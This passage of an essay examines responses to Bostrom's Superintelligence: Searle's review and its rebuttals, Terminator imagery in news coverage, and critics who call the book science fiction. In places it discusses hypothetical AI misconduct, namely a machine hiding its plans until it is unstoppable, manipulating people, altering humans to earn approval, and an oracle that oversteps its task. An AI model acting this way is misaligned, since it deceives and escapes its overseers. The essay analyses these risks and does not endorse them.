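Vinding quotes the older definition in *Consciousness* and argues that no unconscious system could satisfy it, because wisdom includes judging how much suffering matters, and a system that has never felt anything doesn't know what "suffering" refers to. The science of mind also depends partly on reports of what experiences are like, which such a system couldn't supply. This is a good objection to the way the older definition leaves open whether a superintelligence would be conscious. It has less force against the book's definition, since "virtually all" allows for exceptions. A system that excelled at engineering, strategy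 and persuasion without any grasp of suffering might not be wise, but it could still do everything Bostrom fears.

### Searle's review

Searle, who taught at Berkeley, died in September 2025 (Quillette, 2025). His review of *Superintelligence* and Luciano Floridi's *The 4th Revolution*, "What Your Computer Can't Know", appeared in the 9 October 2014 issue of The New York Review of Books. Searle wrote that Bostrom warned of an "impending apocalypse" and that intelligent computers would come "soon", though Bostrom expected them later than the experts he had surveyed did. Floridi wrote to the editors that Searle had misread his book too, crediting him with a revolution in human self-understanding that he had explicitly attributed to Alan Turing.

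The word "computer" once meant a person who did sums, and Searle's argument starts from the difference between such a person and a machine. New Savanna's *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite* (2017) quotes him as saying that a person who adds 2 and 2 really is adding, whatever anybody else thinks. A pocket calculator's electrical states amount to addition only because people interpret them that way. Preston explains the reasoning in a conference paper. Computation is the handling of symbols by rules, and something is a symbol only to someone who treats it as one. The meaning of a thought belongs to the thought itself, so computation can never be enough to produce meaning.

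Searle had made a related point in 1980 with a thought experiment called the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a set of instructions in English. People pass in notes in Chinese, and he follows the instructions to write replies that convince them he knows the language, though he doesn't understand a word of it. Searle thinks that a computer running a program understands no more than the man does.

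Searle then argues that a program could simulate a brain without creating consciousness. A computer model of a heart doesn't pump blood, but an artificial heart does, because it duplicates what the organ does physically. To be conscious, an artificial brain would have to duplicate whatever causes consciousness in real brains. He doesn't insist on living tissue, since artificial hearts work without muscle, and he admits that nobody knows how much of the brain's chemistry is essential.

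Searle's next premise is that nothing unconscious really believes or wants anything. An earlier article in The New York Review of Books summarised this part of his philosophy as the claim that all mental phenomena are "either actually or potentially conscious". On this argument a computer has no motives, so Searle concludes that the prospect of superintelligent computers rising up to kill people "is not a real danger".

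To conclude that machines without motives pose no danger, he needs one more premise. He grants that behaviour is enough for many purposes, and that nobody cares whether a computer that flies aeroplanes or wins at chess is conscious. But he writes that for people who fear "a maliciously motivated superintelligence", the malice has to be real, and that it can't be real without consciousness.

Some readers took comfort from this. The Hedgehog Review (2014) opened its article on the review by saying that Searle "wants to reassure us". Levine, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, summarised Searle's conclusion as that computers have no will and endanger people only if people misuse them, as they can misuse fires and nuclear reactions. The comparison doesn't support the conclusion very well, because fires and reactors have no will either and both have killed people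 by accident.

### Where the argument misses the book

Bostrom disagrees with Searle about whether machines could have minds, but he could concede that point without changing his case for caution. He would have to reject Searle's premise that the danger depends on a real malicious motive. Searle's review contradicts *Superintelligence* here, because Bostrom's machine has no malice and is dangerous because of its skill at bringing about results that nobody wanted. COVE, an educational site, passed on a similar error. Its summary in *John R. Searle, “What Your Computer Can’t Know” (2014)* describes Searle as criticising "the notions of machine consciousness presented by Nick Bostrom", though Bostrom's argument contains no such notion.

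In its reply, MIRI pointed out that Searle mentions neither page 22 nor the endnote about him. It also responded to his claim that Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, didn't literally play chess because it wasn't conscious of playing. MIRI asked readers to imagine being trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue steers a robotic knight that can crush them. They would care much more about which moves the program tends to make and how good it is at chess than about whether it meets a strict definition of "chess player." MIRI compared Bostrom's superintelligence to a Deep Blue whose board is the physical world.

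Ordinary software has already done damage without understanding anything. MIRI gives the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in forty-five minutes in 2012 because of a faulty algorithm. In chapter 1, Bostrom describes the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another briefly wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market. He stresses that those programs weren't particularly intelligent and that the threat they posed is fundamentally different from the one the book goes on to discuss. The crash shows that a program can cause a disaster by following a sensible-looking instruction, but not that a program could plan one.

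In *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?*, a post on the blog of Bostrom's publisher, the mathematician Olle Häggström takes up the question of planning. He provisionally accepts Searle's Chinese room argument and borrows a prefix from a 1994 paper by Todd Moody, in which "z" stands for zombie, a being that behaves like a conscious person but has no experience. If a computer can't have desires, it can still have z-desires, which are structures in the program that affect its behaviour as desires affect a person's.

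Häggström's example is a chess program that tunes itself by playing thousands of fast games against its own earlier versions. It may come to value having both its rooks on the same file and keep moving them there, though no programmer told it to. It has then formed a z-desire of its own. Searle accepted that unconscious robots could kill every human in sight if a conscious person programmed them to, but he found it unrealistic that they might set out to do so by themselves. The chess example shows that an unconscious program can acquire an aim that nobody gave it.

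The chess program's new aim concerns only chess, because the program can't consider anything else, so the example doesn't show that a machine could form an aim that threatened people. That would require general intelligence. But Searle can't consistently rule out such an aim, because, as Häggström reports, he had accepted that a program might in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. A person can form the desire to wipe out humanity, so a program that duplicated that person's behaviour could form the corresponding z-desire.

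The AI researcher Bill Hibbard replied within days of the review. His *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (2014) argues that AI is dangerous because of how it behaves, whatever its inner life. He quotes Searle's remark that if the inner processes are wrong, "the behavior that results is irrelevant". The quotation is a little unfair to Searle, who was writing about how to build an artificial brain, where behaviour alone wouldn't prove success. Hibbard's examples of harm without malice are more convincing. A machine rewarded for people's approval might find it easier to alter the people than to please them, and competing companies might be too hurried to check.

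### The best case for Searle

Searle's defenders could object to Bostrom's predictions by starting from Searle's view of causes. According to a review of his *Consciousness and Language* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Searle holds that a causal explanation has to cite real features of the world. He thinks information processing isn't one, because an observer can read it into any system. If a machine's goals exist only in an observer's interpretation, it is odd to predict from them, as Bostrom does, that the machine will protect itself or gather resources.

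But some interpretations are better than others. Someone who assumes Deep Blue is trying to win will predict its moves much better than someone who assumes it is trying to lose. Searle agrees that the electrical events inside the machine are real, and "goal" can serve as shorthand for a pattern in them. MIRI was willing to drop the word, since Bostrom's argument works without it.

Part of the disagreement is about words. When Almond (2009) asked Searle whether a computer could think, Searle answered that it depended on what "computer" and "think" meant, and he took thinking to be a conscious process. In 1997 he had argued in print with the philosopher David Chalmers about whether words like "belief" can also refer to unconscious processes that do the same job. If motivation includes feeling by definition, the screw factory's planner has no motivation, but it still buys the generator.

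A better defence is that a machine might need something like human consciousness to match people at planning or at understanding other minds. MIRI conceded that nobody can rule this out. If it is true, and if Searle is right that no program can be conscious, then no program could be superintelligent and the danger from software would disappear. New Savanna treated the point about calculators as a quibble and this as the real question. If specifically human biochemistry turns out to be necessary, it said, "artificial cleverness is all we'll ever get".

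The claim that some dangerous abilities require consciousness would be a serious objection to the book, but it goes further than Searle did, since he allowed that a program could match the brain's outward behaviour. Anyone who makes it has to name an ability that matters to the danger and explain why it needs experience, and nobody yet knows what experience contributes to human thinking. The objection would also leave other routes to superintelligence open. Searle's hypothetical artificial brain, made of a new material that reproduces the brain's causal powers, would be conscious and by his standards could have real malice, as could a biologically enhanced human.

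### Where consciousness does matter

Bostrom brings up consciousness twice when he discusses what would make certain futures bad. In chapter 8 he describes "mind crime", the mistreatment of minds inside a computer. A superintelligence trying to understand human psychology might simulate people in such detail that the simulations were conscious. It could create enormous numbers of them, experiment on them and delete them when it had learned enough. Sealing the machine off from the world would not prevent this harm, because it would happen inside the machine.

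Bostrom raises the opposite worry in Chapter 11. In a world of many competing digital minds, employers might find it cheaper to replace whole minds with specialised modules that each do one task and are not conscious. The economy could keep growing and producing marvels with nobody left to enjoy them. He calls this a "Disneyland without children". Fitch, in his interview, grouped it with cases of an AI that takes its instructions too literally, but in the book it results from competition and could happen without any single machine going wrong.

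Both passages are about what would be worth caring about. A reader could reject them and still accept the argument that an uncontrolled superintelligence might kill everyone, because that argument depends on what the machine could do. Mind crime has since become a separate subject. Ethics Unwrapped discusses Nathan Rourke's 2025 book *Mind Crime*, which is mainly about the possible abuse and suffering of digital minds and treats human extinction as a separate question.

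Searle's philosophy would have had more bearing on these two chapters than on the argument he attacked. If no program can be conscious, the simulated people in chapter 8 can't suffer, so mind crime on ordinary computers is impossible. Digital descendants couldn't enjoy anything either. A civilisation that moved entirely into software, believing that it had survived, would immediately become the society without conscious beings that Bostrom compares to a Disneyland without children.

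## Robots and Terminator pictures

The Terminator in newspaper pictures is usually the T-800, a muscular android with a gun and a metal skeleton under its skin, from a film series that began in 1984. Someone who sees it beside an article about Bostrom's book could conclude that the danger has a body, carries a weapon, hates people, attacks in the open, and can be fought. The idea that it hates people is the easiest to reject, because Bostrom's machine kills for resources and bears nobody ill will. The other four take more checking, since the book partly supports some of them.

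### Body, gun, open attack and resistance

In chapter 6, Bostrom considers what an AI could do if it existed only as software. He thinks it would need skills more than a body. A machine far better than any person at persuasion, research, strategy or making money could get people to act for it, then use what it gained to get more. He told Oxford University Press that a superintelligence that couldn't directly affect the physical world might manipulate people into doing its bidding, or into giving it what it needed to build its own technology. In the same way, a president can start a war without leaving the office because other people carry out the orders. Torres made a similar point against Shermer in 2017, arguing that a superintelligence wouldn't need "a Terminator-like body" because it could act through any electronic device within reach, from laboratory equipment to satellites.

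A sceptic could reply that many brilliant people have no influence, and that factories and mines need physical labour. This is a reasonable doubt about chapter 6, and how much it matters depends on how far the machine's abilities exceed ours. But it doesn't support using a Terminator picture to illustrate the book, because Bostrom thinks a machine without a body would be dangerous and the sceptic doubts it.

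One scenario in chapter 6 of *Superintelligence* includes mosquito-like robots, so an illustrator could draw a robot and still follow the text. But that robot would look nothing like a man, and it would be a tool that the AI made late in its plan. The gun in Terminator pictures is also misleading, because it suggests that the trouble starts with armed machines and that banning them would end it, whereas in the book the trouble can start with a paperclip company.

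In chapter 6, Bostrom expects the machine to prepare in secret and act openly only once nobody can stop it. A picture of an attacking robot therefore shows the last stage and leaves out the earlier one. Bostrom told his publisher that films would never show a future in which nothing unusual happens until everyone is suddenly dead, but that he thought this much likelier than "square-jawed men" with machine guns holding off an army of robots.

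The idea that people could fight back is the most misleading of the five because it contradicts the book. Bostrom asked the publisher's readers to think about the other great apes, which could bash our skulls in if they felt we were taking their territory. He doubted that the apes would do much better if every human had an off-switch on the back of the neck. His comparison applies only to a superintelligence, since people could switch off a weak machine that misbehaved. Resistance would come too late against a machine with a decisive strategic advantage. People who expect a war may think they can wait until the machines attack, but Bostrom wants the control problem solved before a superintelligence exists.

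### The publisher's robot

In an interview on his publisher's blog, Bostrom was asked whether we should stop building robots. He answered that the concern in his book "has nothing in particular to do with robotics", and that the danger lies in a future machine's mind, not its body. Just after his answer about *The Terminator*, the page carries a stock picture captioned "Futuristic man". Its main picture, a photograph from Flickr, is credited as "Humanrobo".

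Like the pictures, four of the eight questions invite the film version: whether the machine would be evil, whether this would be like *Terminator*, whether people could remove the batteries, and whether to stop building robots. An interviewer may ask such things to let the author correct them, and Bostrom did, but nobody gave him the chance to correct the pictures.

On 24 September 2014, the Oxford Martin School republished Oxford University Press's interview with Bostrom word for word, but with a different picture, whose label mentions pointing and no robot. Since the text is identical, the robot in the press's picture can't have come from anything Bostrom said in the interview. Someone at the press chose it, probably because an article about artificial intelligence needed a picture and stock libraries have many pictures of robots.

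The same press chose a better image for the cover of the book itself, an owl. It comes from the book's opening fable, in which some sparrows decide to raise an owl to help them build nests and look after their young, and put off the question of how to tame it. An owl has a body and claws, so it could also mislead a literal-minded reader. But an owl can be dangerous to sparrows without hating them, and the sparrows need to work out how to tame it before they bring an egg home.

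*More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, by Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues, cites earlier research on news photographs which concluded that when picture and text conflict, the picture often shapes readers' impressions more than the text does. If that also holds for blog posts, some of the publisher's readers probably remembered the robot and forgot the sentence about robotics.

### Robots on other people's stories

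Salon interviewed Bostrom for an article published on 17 August 2014 under a headline about a "robot apocalypse". In the quotations, he talks about paperclips, paralysed faces and vats of brain tissue, but never mentions robots. The writer brings up Skynet twice and Keanu Reeves once, but is otherwise quite careful, noting how many "mights" and "coulds" the book contains and answering the question of what will happen with "nobody knows". The article is mostly consistent with the book, unlike its headline. Slate's alternative headline, which begins "Robots Aren't Out to Get You", is right about the lack of malice but presents an excerpt about goals as if it were about robots.

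These examples and the publisher's page all date from the first months after publication. Most later robot pictures illustrate stories about AI in general, and an editor who uses a Terminator there hasn't misreported Bostrom, whatever the picture's other faults. For example, IBTimes UK's *Rise of the Terminator?* reports a poll in which 62% of Britons believed that killer robots would become reality, along with their opinions of driverless cars and household robots. The headlines of January 2015 were about an open letter on AI safety. Gaskell (2019) covered a report that criticised Terminator imagery, and the article appeared under a picture adapted from *Terminator 3*.

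The most extreme case comes from 2023, when warnings of extinction from AI researchers and executives were in the news. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* quotes the headline "Humans Could Go Extinct When Evil Superhuman AI Robots Rise Up Like the Terminator!" "Could" hedges the extinction, but "when" treats the uprising as certain. The story was not about *Superintelligence*, but if it had been, nearly every word after "when" would have contradicted the book. TIME's June 2023 cover used the words "The End of Humanity", with the letters A and I standing out. That is alarming, but it doesn't give readers the wrong idea about robots.

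Robot pictures have outlasted the film references. Tania Duarte, who campaigns for better pictures of AI, said in Capacity Media's *AI's image problem* that people writing about Google's Gemini, a language model, had little official material to use and generated pictures of robots instead. These pictures became so common that even professionals took them for Google's own.

### How common the pictures are

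Gaskell wrote up the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a joint project with Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The report describes the Terminator as "the image of choice" for many British news outlets when they discuss AI safety. This is informed opinion, since nobody counted the pictures. The organisers held four workshops between May 2017 and May 2018 with more than 150 people, including AI researchers, literary scholars, journalists and politicians. The report also says people imagine AI with a human body because we think of ourselves as the cleverest animals, we expect machines to do human work, and film needs actors.

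Researchers who counted the pictures disagree about how common robots are. Zhai, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *The thousand faces of images in AI news*, used software to group pictures from the news site AITopics. Robots were the most common type, and became more common between 2015 and 2019. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues looked at 818 pictures from 589 articles in six German newspapers and magazines, from 2019 and from the year after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. They found that people dominated, not robots, and that the pictures mostly suited the articles. They also report an earlier study by Kong, in which people appeared in 72% of the *New York Times*'s pictures of AI and 85% of *China Daily*'s. The pictures in Kong's study that showed an application of AI typically showed a humanoid robot.

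Some of the disagreement must come from the material studied. The German study covers only serious national titles. The team had checked tabloids and found few illustrated articles on AI there, so the result doesn't extend to tabloids, where one would expect Terminator pictures. The study also included only articles with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the headline or subtitle, which might have excluded a story headed "Killer robots".

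The subject of the article probably matters more. Most news about AI concerns companies, products and politicians, which editors can illustrate with photographs, but they can't photograph a future danger. *Robots and Code*, a case study of how serious German media illustrated the risks of AI between January and September 2024, reports that robots, androids and code from science fiction appear particularly in articles about possible dangers. The study examines selected articles, so it can't show how often this happens, but the pattern would explain how robots could be a minority of all AI pictures and still be the usual picture for the kind of story that mentions Bostrom. No study in this group isolates coverage of *Superintelligence*, and the number of reviews illustrated with a robot is unknown.

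### The tone of the news

Researchers who complain about Terminator pictures often assume that news about AI is negative too. Garvey and Maskal (2020) tested this in *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence*, using a Google tool to score how positive or negative news from 1956 to 2018 was. They found no support for a negative bias. They coined "Terminator Syndrome" for the belief that negative coverage, and Terminator imagery in particular, is to blame for public worry about AI, and they thought this belief discouraged scientists from talking to journalists and the public.

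Smaller studies found similar results for those years. *From Skynet to Siri* (2018), a University of Delaware thesis on three newspapers and a cable news network, found that most stories were positive, although runaway science was one of the two most common ways of presenting AI. *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI* sampled 90 newspaper articles on AI in health, of which 78 were hopeful and four were negative.

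More recent evidence points to less positive coverage. Freethink cites an analysis of British headlines from early 2023 in which only 13% concerned helpful or otherwise positive uses of AI. *The guarded engagement loop*, a 2026 paper, reports from a large study of global media that most headlines about AI were neutral, but negative ones outnumbered positive ones. So Garvey and Maskal may be right about the six decades they covered but not about the period since ChatGPT.

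Tone is a poor guide to accuracy. A sentiment score depends on the words in a text, so a sober summary of Bostrom's chapter 8 would score as negative and a sensational article about friendly robot butlers as positive. Negative stories aren't always about killer machines, either. *Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence*, which covers 7,840 American articles, found that liberal-leaning outlets were more averse to AI than conservative ones, partly because they worried more that it would magnify social biases. Garvey and Maskal's test also measures only text, so a newspaper could do very well on it while illustrating its even-handed articles with pictures of the Terminator.

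### What readers make of robots

The best numbers on public ideas of AI come from *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal), an online survey of 1,078 people, weighted to represent the British population. The survey let those who had heard of AI describe it as they would to a friend, and 622 did. Of these, 156 (25%) mentioned robots. The abstract reports that 25% of respondents "thought it meant robots", which overstates the result. Someone can mention robots without equating them with AI, and 156 people are about 14% of everyone surveyed.

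The researchers then showed people eight statements about what AI might do. The table gives the four that most people recognised, with the share who had heard each one, the share who felt concerned about it and the share who thought it likely.

| Statement (shortened) | Had heard it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| We rely too much on machines, which replace people | 55% | 51% | 35% |
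| AI makes daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 48% |
| Computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| AI gives our military smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 42% |

The statement about powerful computers, which the researchers call "Uprising", involves no robots or malice, and is closer to Bostrom's argument than most of the headlines. Nearly half the public had heard it, but the survey can't show where. Only 14 people mentioned any fiction when describing AI, and two of those named *The Terminator*. Cave and colleagues were surprised that people with lower incomes and less education were less likely to have heard it than others (39% against 47%), given how often tabloids illustrate ordinary AI news with the T-800. If the pictures were the main source, one might expect the reverse, though tabloid readers and poorer people are not the same group.

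People seem to find machines more frightening when they have bodies. World Economic Forum (2017) describes Royal Society research in which people worried most that a robot acting on what it had learned would physically hurt them. They regarded machines close to their users, such as household robots and self-driving cars, as very risky, and AI in policing and healthcare as less risky. Films may add to the fear. Naneva showed people identical robots and varied whether they seemed fictional. People who thought the robots were real reported warmer attitudes to them, and to robots in general, than people who thought they were fictional, but a test of unspoken attitudes found no such difference.

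Robot pictures could reassure people about superintelligence just as easily as frighten them, though critics usually conclude that the pictures are too frightening. Someone who thinks the danger is a metal man with a gun has no reason to worry when there are none around, and a program in a data centre seems harmless. Neither Naneva's experiment nor the surveys tested this, since none of them included questions about superintelligence or the book.

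### Choosing a better picture

Better Images of AI, a project that grew out of these complaints, opened a free picture library in December 2021. Its guide, *Better Images of AI* (Dihal and Duarte, 2023), draws on a year-long study of four roundtables and four workshops with over 100 experts. Dihal and Duarte advise editors to avoid white robots, glowing brains, descending code, the colour blue and science fiction references, among other things. They object to androids with guns because these spread fear about AI in general and misrepresent what real autonomous weapons look like. In 2025 two other groups released a 38-page handbook on illustrating AI with archive pictures (AIhub, *Playbook released with guidance on creating images of AI*, 2025).

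Dihal and Duarte's guide would be only partly useful to an editor illustrating a review of *Superintelligence*. Its principle of honesty is that a picture should show what an AI system can do "and nothing more". That works for a story about medical software, but Bostrom's subject is a machine that didn't exist when he wrote, so any picture of it would break the rule. Dihal and Duarte also warn against suggesting that AI acts independently, because this hides the people responsible for it. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence really could act independently, and that its makers would be responsible for having let it. They also describe AI technologies as "highly specialised", which was already an odd description a few months after ChatGPT came out.

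The advice to show the people who build and use AI suits the book much better than robot pictures do. Photographs of programmers at their desks would attract fewer readers, but Bostrom spends half the book on what people like them ought to do before anyone builds a superintelligent machine.

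## Treating the book as science fiction

A journalist can present *Superintelligence* as science fiction even without using a picture of a robot. Some reviewers mention a novel or film in the first paragraph to start from something familiar, which does no harm by itself, and then turn to the argument. Others retell Bostrom's scenarios as if they were film plots, which can misstate the book. A few critics reject the argument because novelists and screenwriters thought of it first, but they seldom explain why an argument's origin should count against it.

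### A novel as a way in

Ronald Bailey opens his review for Reason with Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, in which humanity destroyed its thinking machines long ago and made building another punishable by death. He uses this to ask whether people should permit intelligent machines at all. At the end he returns to the novels and notes that Herbert's humans managed to overthrow their machines, whereas he thinks Bostrom is probably right that nobody could switch off a superintelligence or change its goals. The comparison helps him paraphrase the book fairly on that point.

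*Dune* is a poor guide to what Bostrom recommends, since Frank Herbert's characters deal with dangerous AI by banning it. Bostrom told Oxford University Press that he considered the question of whether to stop building AIs "somewhat idle", because too many people in too many fields have strong reasons to keep making small advances.

Dan Gordon begins his review for Issues in Science and Technology by writing that people have worried about machines with no use for us at least since the Talmud mentioned golems, the artificial creatures of Jewish legend. He adds that science fiction authors from Isaac Asimov to Vernor Vinge have explored the subject since, and that "We've thought about this a lot." He also jokes that Bostrom wants a "League of Extraordinary Humans" and lifetime jobs for philosophers.

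But Gordon calls the book a serious argument, and his main doubt, which is unrelated to golems, is that nobody knows what would turn the software of 2015, which adjusted a statistical model to fit training examples, into general intelligence. Without that knowledge, nobody can be confident that a rule installed beforehand would restrain the machine's motives. Gordon is right in his opening that the worry is old.

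### Scenarios as film plots

The MetaFilter post *Artificial Intelligence as an existential threat* presents the book as support for fears of Skynet. It opens by joking that films have taught us to expect "a seemingly hopeless battle" for survival. The word "seemingly" fits films, where the battle looks hopeless until the heroes win. Bostrom doesn't expect a battle, so the post contradicts the book on that point, though it is right that he wants people to worry.

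Several commenters then argued against the film's scenario. One pointed out that chess programs had become better than people without killing anybody, and thought there would be a problem only if someone spent billions on software designed "to act like a movie villain". This is a good answer to Skynet, but it doesn't apply to Bostrom's machine, which has an ordinary job. Another expected AI to resemble the programs in Ted Chiang's *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, which need a great deal of training to do much of anything, and a third preferred novels in which people gradually merge with their computers. Anybody can find a story to match a forecast they already hold, so comparing stories couldn't settle the question. A commenter who was more than halfway through the book said that the mistreatment of simulated minds had disturbed him most, which nobody would have expected from the post's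 film references.

A film plot can also convey Bostrom's point accurately. *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile (Khatchadourian, 2015), describes Bostrom's doubts about an "oracle", a machine meant only to answer questions. Such a machine might still act in the world to find an answer. In the profile's example, the oracle is asked whether a DeLorean can be turned into a time machine for a trip to 1955, as in *Back to the Future*. It might respond by using a police computer to impound a DeLorean near a clock tower. This is a fair paraphrase because the trouble comes from the machine's effort to answer the question, not from hostility.

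### Good-story bias

Bostrom calls the tendency to imagine only futures that would make entertaining stories "good-story bias". He explained it when Oxford University Press asked him whether superintelligence would be like *Terminator*. A story usually needs a few humanlike heroes in pivotal roles, who face harder and harder challenges over a period long enough for complications. For example, a small team with different skills might have to overcome its quarrels and defeat a machine that looks invincible but has one fatal flaw, "probably related to some sort of emotional hang-up".

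These features all serve the audience. The machine has to act slowly to leave time for a plot, and it needs a flaw for the heroes to discover. The futures shown in films may therefore have little in common with the probable ones. Khatchadourian gives two examples of last-minute rescues that Bostrom finds hard to believe. In *WarGames*, the computer stops just short of starting a nuclear war, and in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the spaceship's computer, HAL 9000, sings helplessly as it is dismantled.

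Bostrom described the bias in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, twelve years before the book. He argued that if films, television and novels shape our sense of which futures are realistic, we should suspect that we overrate the ones that make good stories, because they feel familiar. He asked when the reader last saw a film in which humanity suddenly died out without warning and no other civilisation replaced it.

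As an invented example, suppose that sudden extinction is four times as likely as a long war against robots, but that someone has seen twenty films about the war for every film about sudden extinction. If a future feels plausible in proportion to its likelihood multiplied by its familiarity, the war scores 1 × 20 and sudden extinction scores 4 × 1, so the war feels five times as likely. Bostrom was cautious about the real effect. He put a question mark after "Psychological biases" in the heading of that part of the paper and called the evidence on how people misjudge risks ambiguous.

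The bias is a reason to distrust a feeling, but it isn't evidence that any particular undramatic future is likely. Bostrom concludes that we may want to shift probability towards the existential risks that are hardest to make into good stories, and possibly to raise our estimate of existential risk as a whole. But his general rule is to give more credence to boring hypotheses, and many boring futures contain no catastrophe. AI research might stall, or the machines might be useful but dull. The same rule is a reason to be a little wary of the paperclip machine, which owes some of its fame to being a good story.

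### "Cranks" and sparrows

Bostrom told Khatchadourian that he had never been keen on stories that "just try to present 'wow' ideas", which he compared to films that rely on stunts and explosions. He thinks the question is whether we have a good enough reason to change our beliefs, and somebody being able to imagine something extreme isn't one. He also complained that the subject had traditionally "been occupied by cranks", meaning the popular media, science fiction, and perhaps a retired physicist who can no longer do serious work and writes a popular book instead. He thinks this made academics afraid of looking like crackpots, which largely explains why so little serious work existed. If he is right, calling the subject science fiction does harm even as a joke, because it puts off the people best able to find mistakes in the argument.

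Bostrom does use fiction, but to label and illustrate his ideas, not as evidence for them. His institute had posters of *Brave New World* and HAL 9000 on its walls, and he based its logo, a black diamond, on the monolith from *2001*, tilted onto one corner to suggest instability. In the 2002 paper he cites *Brave New World* as a well-known example of a world government that ends progress for good. He also reminded Khatchadourian that almost every fairy tale about a genie warns people to be careful what they wish for.

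*Superintelligence* opens with a story, "The Unfinished Fable of the Sparrows", which explains the owl on its cover. Only Scronkfinkle, a fretful one-eyed sparrow, thinks the flock should work out how to tame an owl before it looks for an owl egg. The others reply that finding an egg will be hard enough and that they can deal with the details later. Bostrom writes that nobody knows how the story ends, and he dedicates the book to Scronkfinkle.

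Bostrom's fable of the sparrows illustrates the order in which he wants the work done, but it isn't evidence that an AI would resemble an owl. Owls eat sparrows, so the danger is there from the start, whereas Bostrom needs several chapters to argue that a superintelligent machine would be dangerous.

### Critics who point to fiction

Khatchadourian reports that Oren Etzioni called the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex", Asimov's phrase for the fear that machines will surpass their makers and threaten them. Yet Etzioni conceded to Khatchadourian that the field would one day have to face deep philosophical questions. His real disagreement was about timing. He said that nobody responsible expected anything remotely like AI within five to ten years. The reference to Frankenstein adds nothing to this argument, which is about evidence.

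Jaron Lanier, a technology commentator who worked at Microsoft, traced the worry to religion instead. He told Khatchadourian that people were dramatising their beliefs "with an end-of-days scenario". He may be right about some of these people, but he doesn't identify a step in Bostrom's reasoning that fails.

The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) made the case at greater length in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, a lecture at Gresham College in London. He argued that science fiction had helped to motivate Bostrom's revival of the idea of superintelligence, and called the book "much more akin to science fiction" than to technical or philosophical analysis. He advised readers of frightening articles about AI to ask whether the writer had worked with the technology. Writers who hadn't, he argued, might be no better at predicting the future than H. G. Wells or Jules Verne, who were often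 wrong and sometimes right.

Wilks thinks HAL inspired Bostrom's idea of a machine that behaves well until it is strong enough to strike. HAL is the only one of its kind, is good at everything, and has a fixed goal for the mission that the human passengers don't know about. Wilks also says Bostrom's central question, how to get a superintelligence to do what people want, is the one Asimov tried to answer with his laws of robotics.

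The likeness to HAL is real, and HAL is a better comparison than the Terminator because it kills the crew after a calculation about its mission, not out of hatred. But a likeness doesn't show where Bostrom got the idea. Wilks himself traces it to the statistician I. J. Good in 1965 and to Alan Turing in 1951, both before the film *2001*. Turing even considered keeping thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". According to Khatchadourian, Bostrom met these ideas in the 1990s among the Extropians, an online group who hoped technology would end disease and death. He later began a book about many threats to humanity, and its chapter on AI grew until he moved it into its own file. The Extropians may well have read a lot of science fiction, but Wilks doesn't make that case.

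He takes the old pictures of monsters carrying off girls as a sign of Bostrom's "boyhood attraction to monsters and scifi". They support the opposite conclusion, because Bostrom uses them to warn against anthropomorphism.

Wilks's better objections don't depend on fiction. He asks why a machine able to override its programming would always keep the same final goal, when people change theirs as circumstances change. Bostrom answers that the machine would judge any new goal by its present one and usually reject it. Wilks also asks why several superintelligences would fight until only one was left, since cooperation with equals seems to be a mark of intelligence. Bostrom thinks the first might get so far ahead that it never had an equal, but that depends on a fast takeoff, which he hasn't established. Wilks then suggests that a superintelligence might revere humanity, as religious people have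 revered their creators, but this is the same kind of speculation he objects to in Bostrom.

### When a fictional origin matters

After describing an intelligence explosion, I. J. Good remarked that people seldom made the point outside science fiction. He added, in a passage that Khatchadourian quotes, that "it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously."

The record of science fiction supports his "sometimes". Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a short history of research on existential risk, find many of the field's themes in earlier literature. In 1826 Mary Shelley described a plague that helps to wipe out all but one of the human race, and in an 1863 essay Samuel Butler raised the possibility of a catastrophe caused by machines. H. G. Wells wrote in 1914 about scientists releasing the powers of nature to cause unprecedented destruction. In 1933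 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. Other ideas, such as Wells's time machine, remain fiction.

Probability theory gives a more general answer. Suppose that someone thinks there is a 20% chance that advanced AI will be dangerous. Stories about dangerous machines sell, so writers would very probably produce them whether or not the danger was real. If the probability is 95% in both cases, learning that such stories exist leaves the estimate where it was:

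(0.95 × 0.2) ÷ (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.8) = 0.2

*The Terminator* is therefore not evidence for or against Bostrom's conclusion. But by the same reasoning, a fear of AI that comes only from films is not evidence either, and a critic can fairly say so to someone who bought *Superintelligence* because of *The Terminator*.

Beard and Torres think that early exposure to speculative fiction strongly influenced many scholars of existential risk. If ten researchers find an idea natural because they grew up with the same novels, their agreement is much weaker evidence for it than the agreement of ten people who reached it separately.

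A fictional origin doesn't count against premises that readers can check without the story. Without HAL, the sparrows or the paperclips, Bostrom could still point to Eurisko, a program that taught itself a naval war game in 1981. After ten thousand practice matches, it chose a fleet of thousands of small ships that couldn't move, most of them expendable, and beat its human opponents in a national tournament. They insisted on a rule change, but Eurisko won again the next year by making its damaged ships sink themselves. Eurisko was far from superintelligent, and a game is much simpler than the world. But it actually won by methods its opponents hadn't expected, and a critic who thinks this is irrelevant to more capable machines has to explain why.

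### Science fiction in British news

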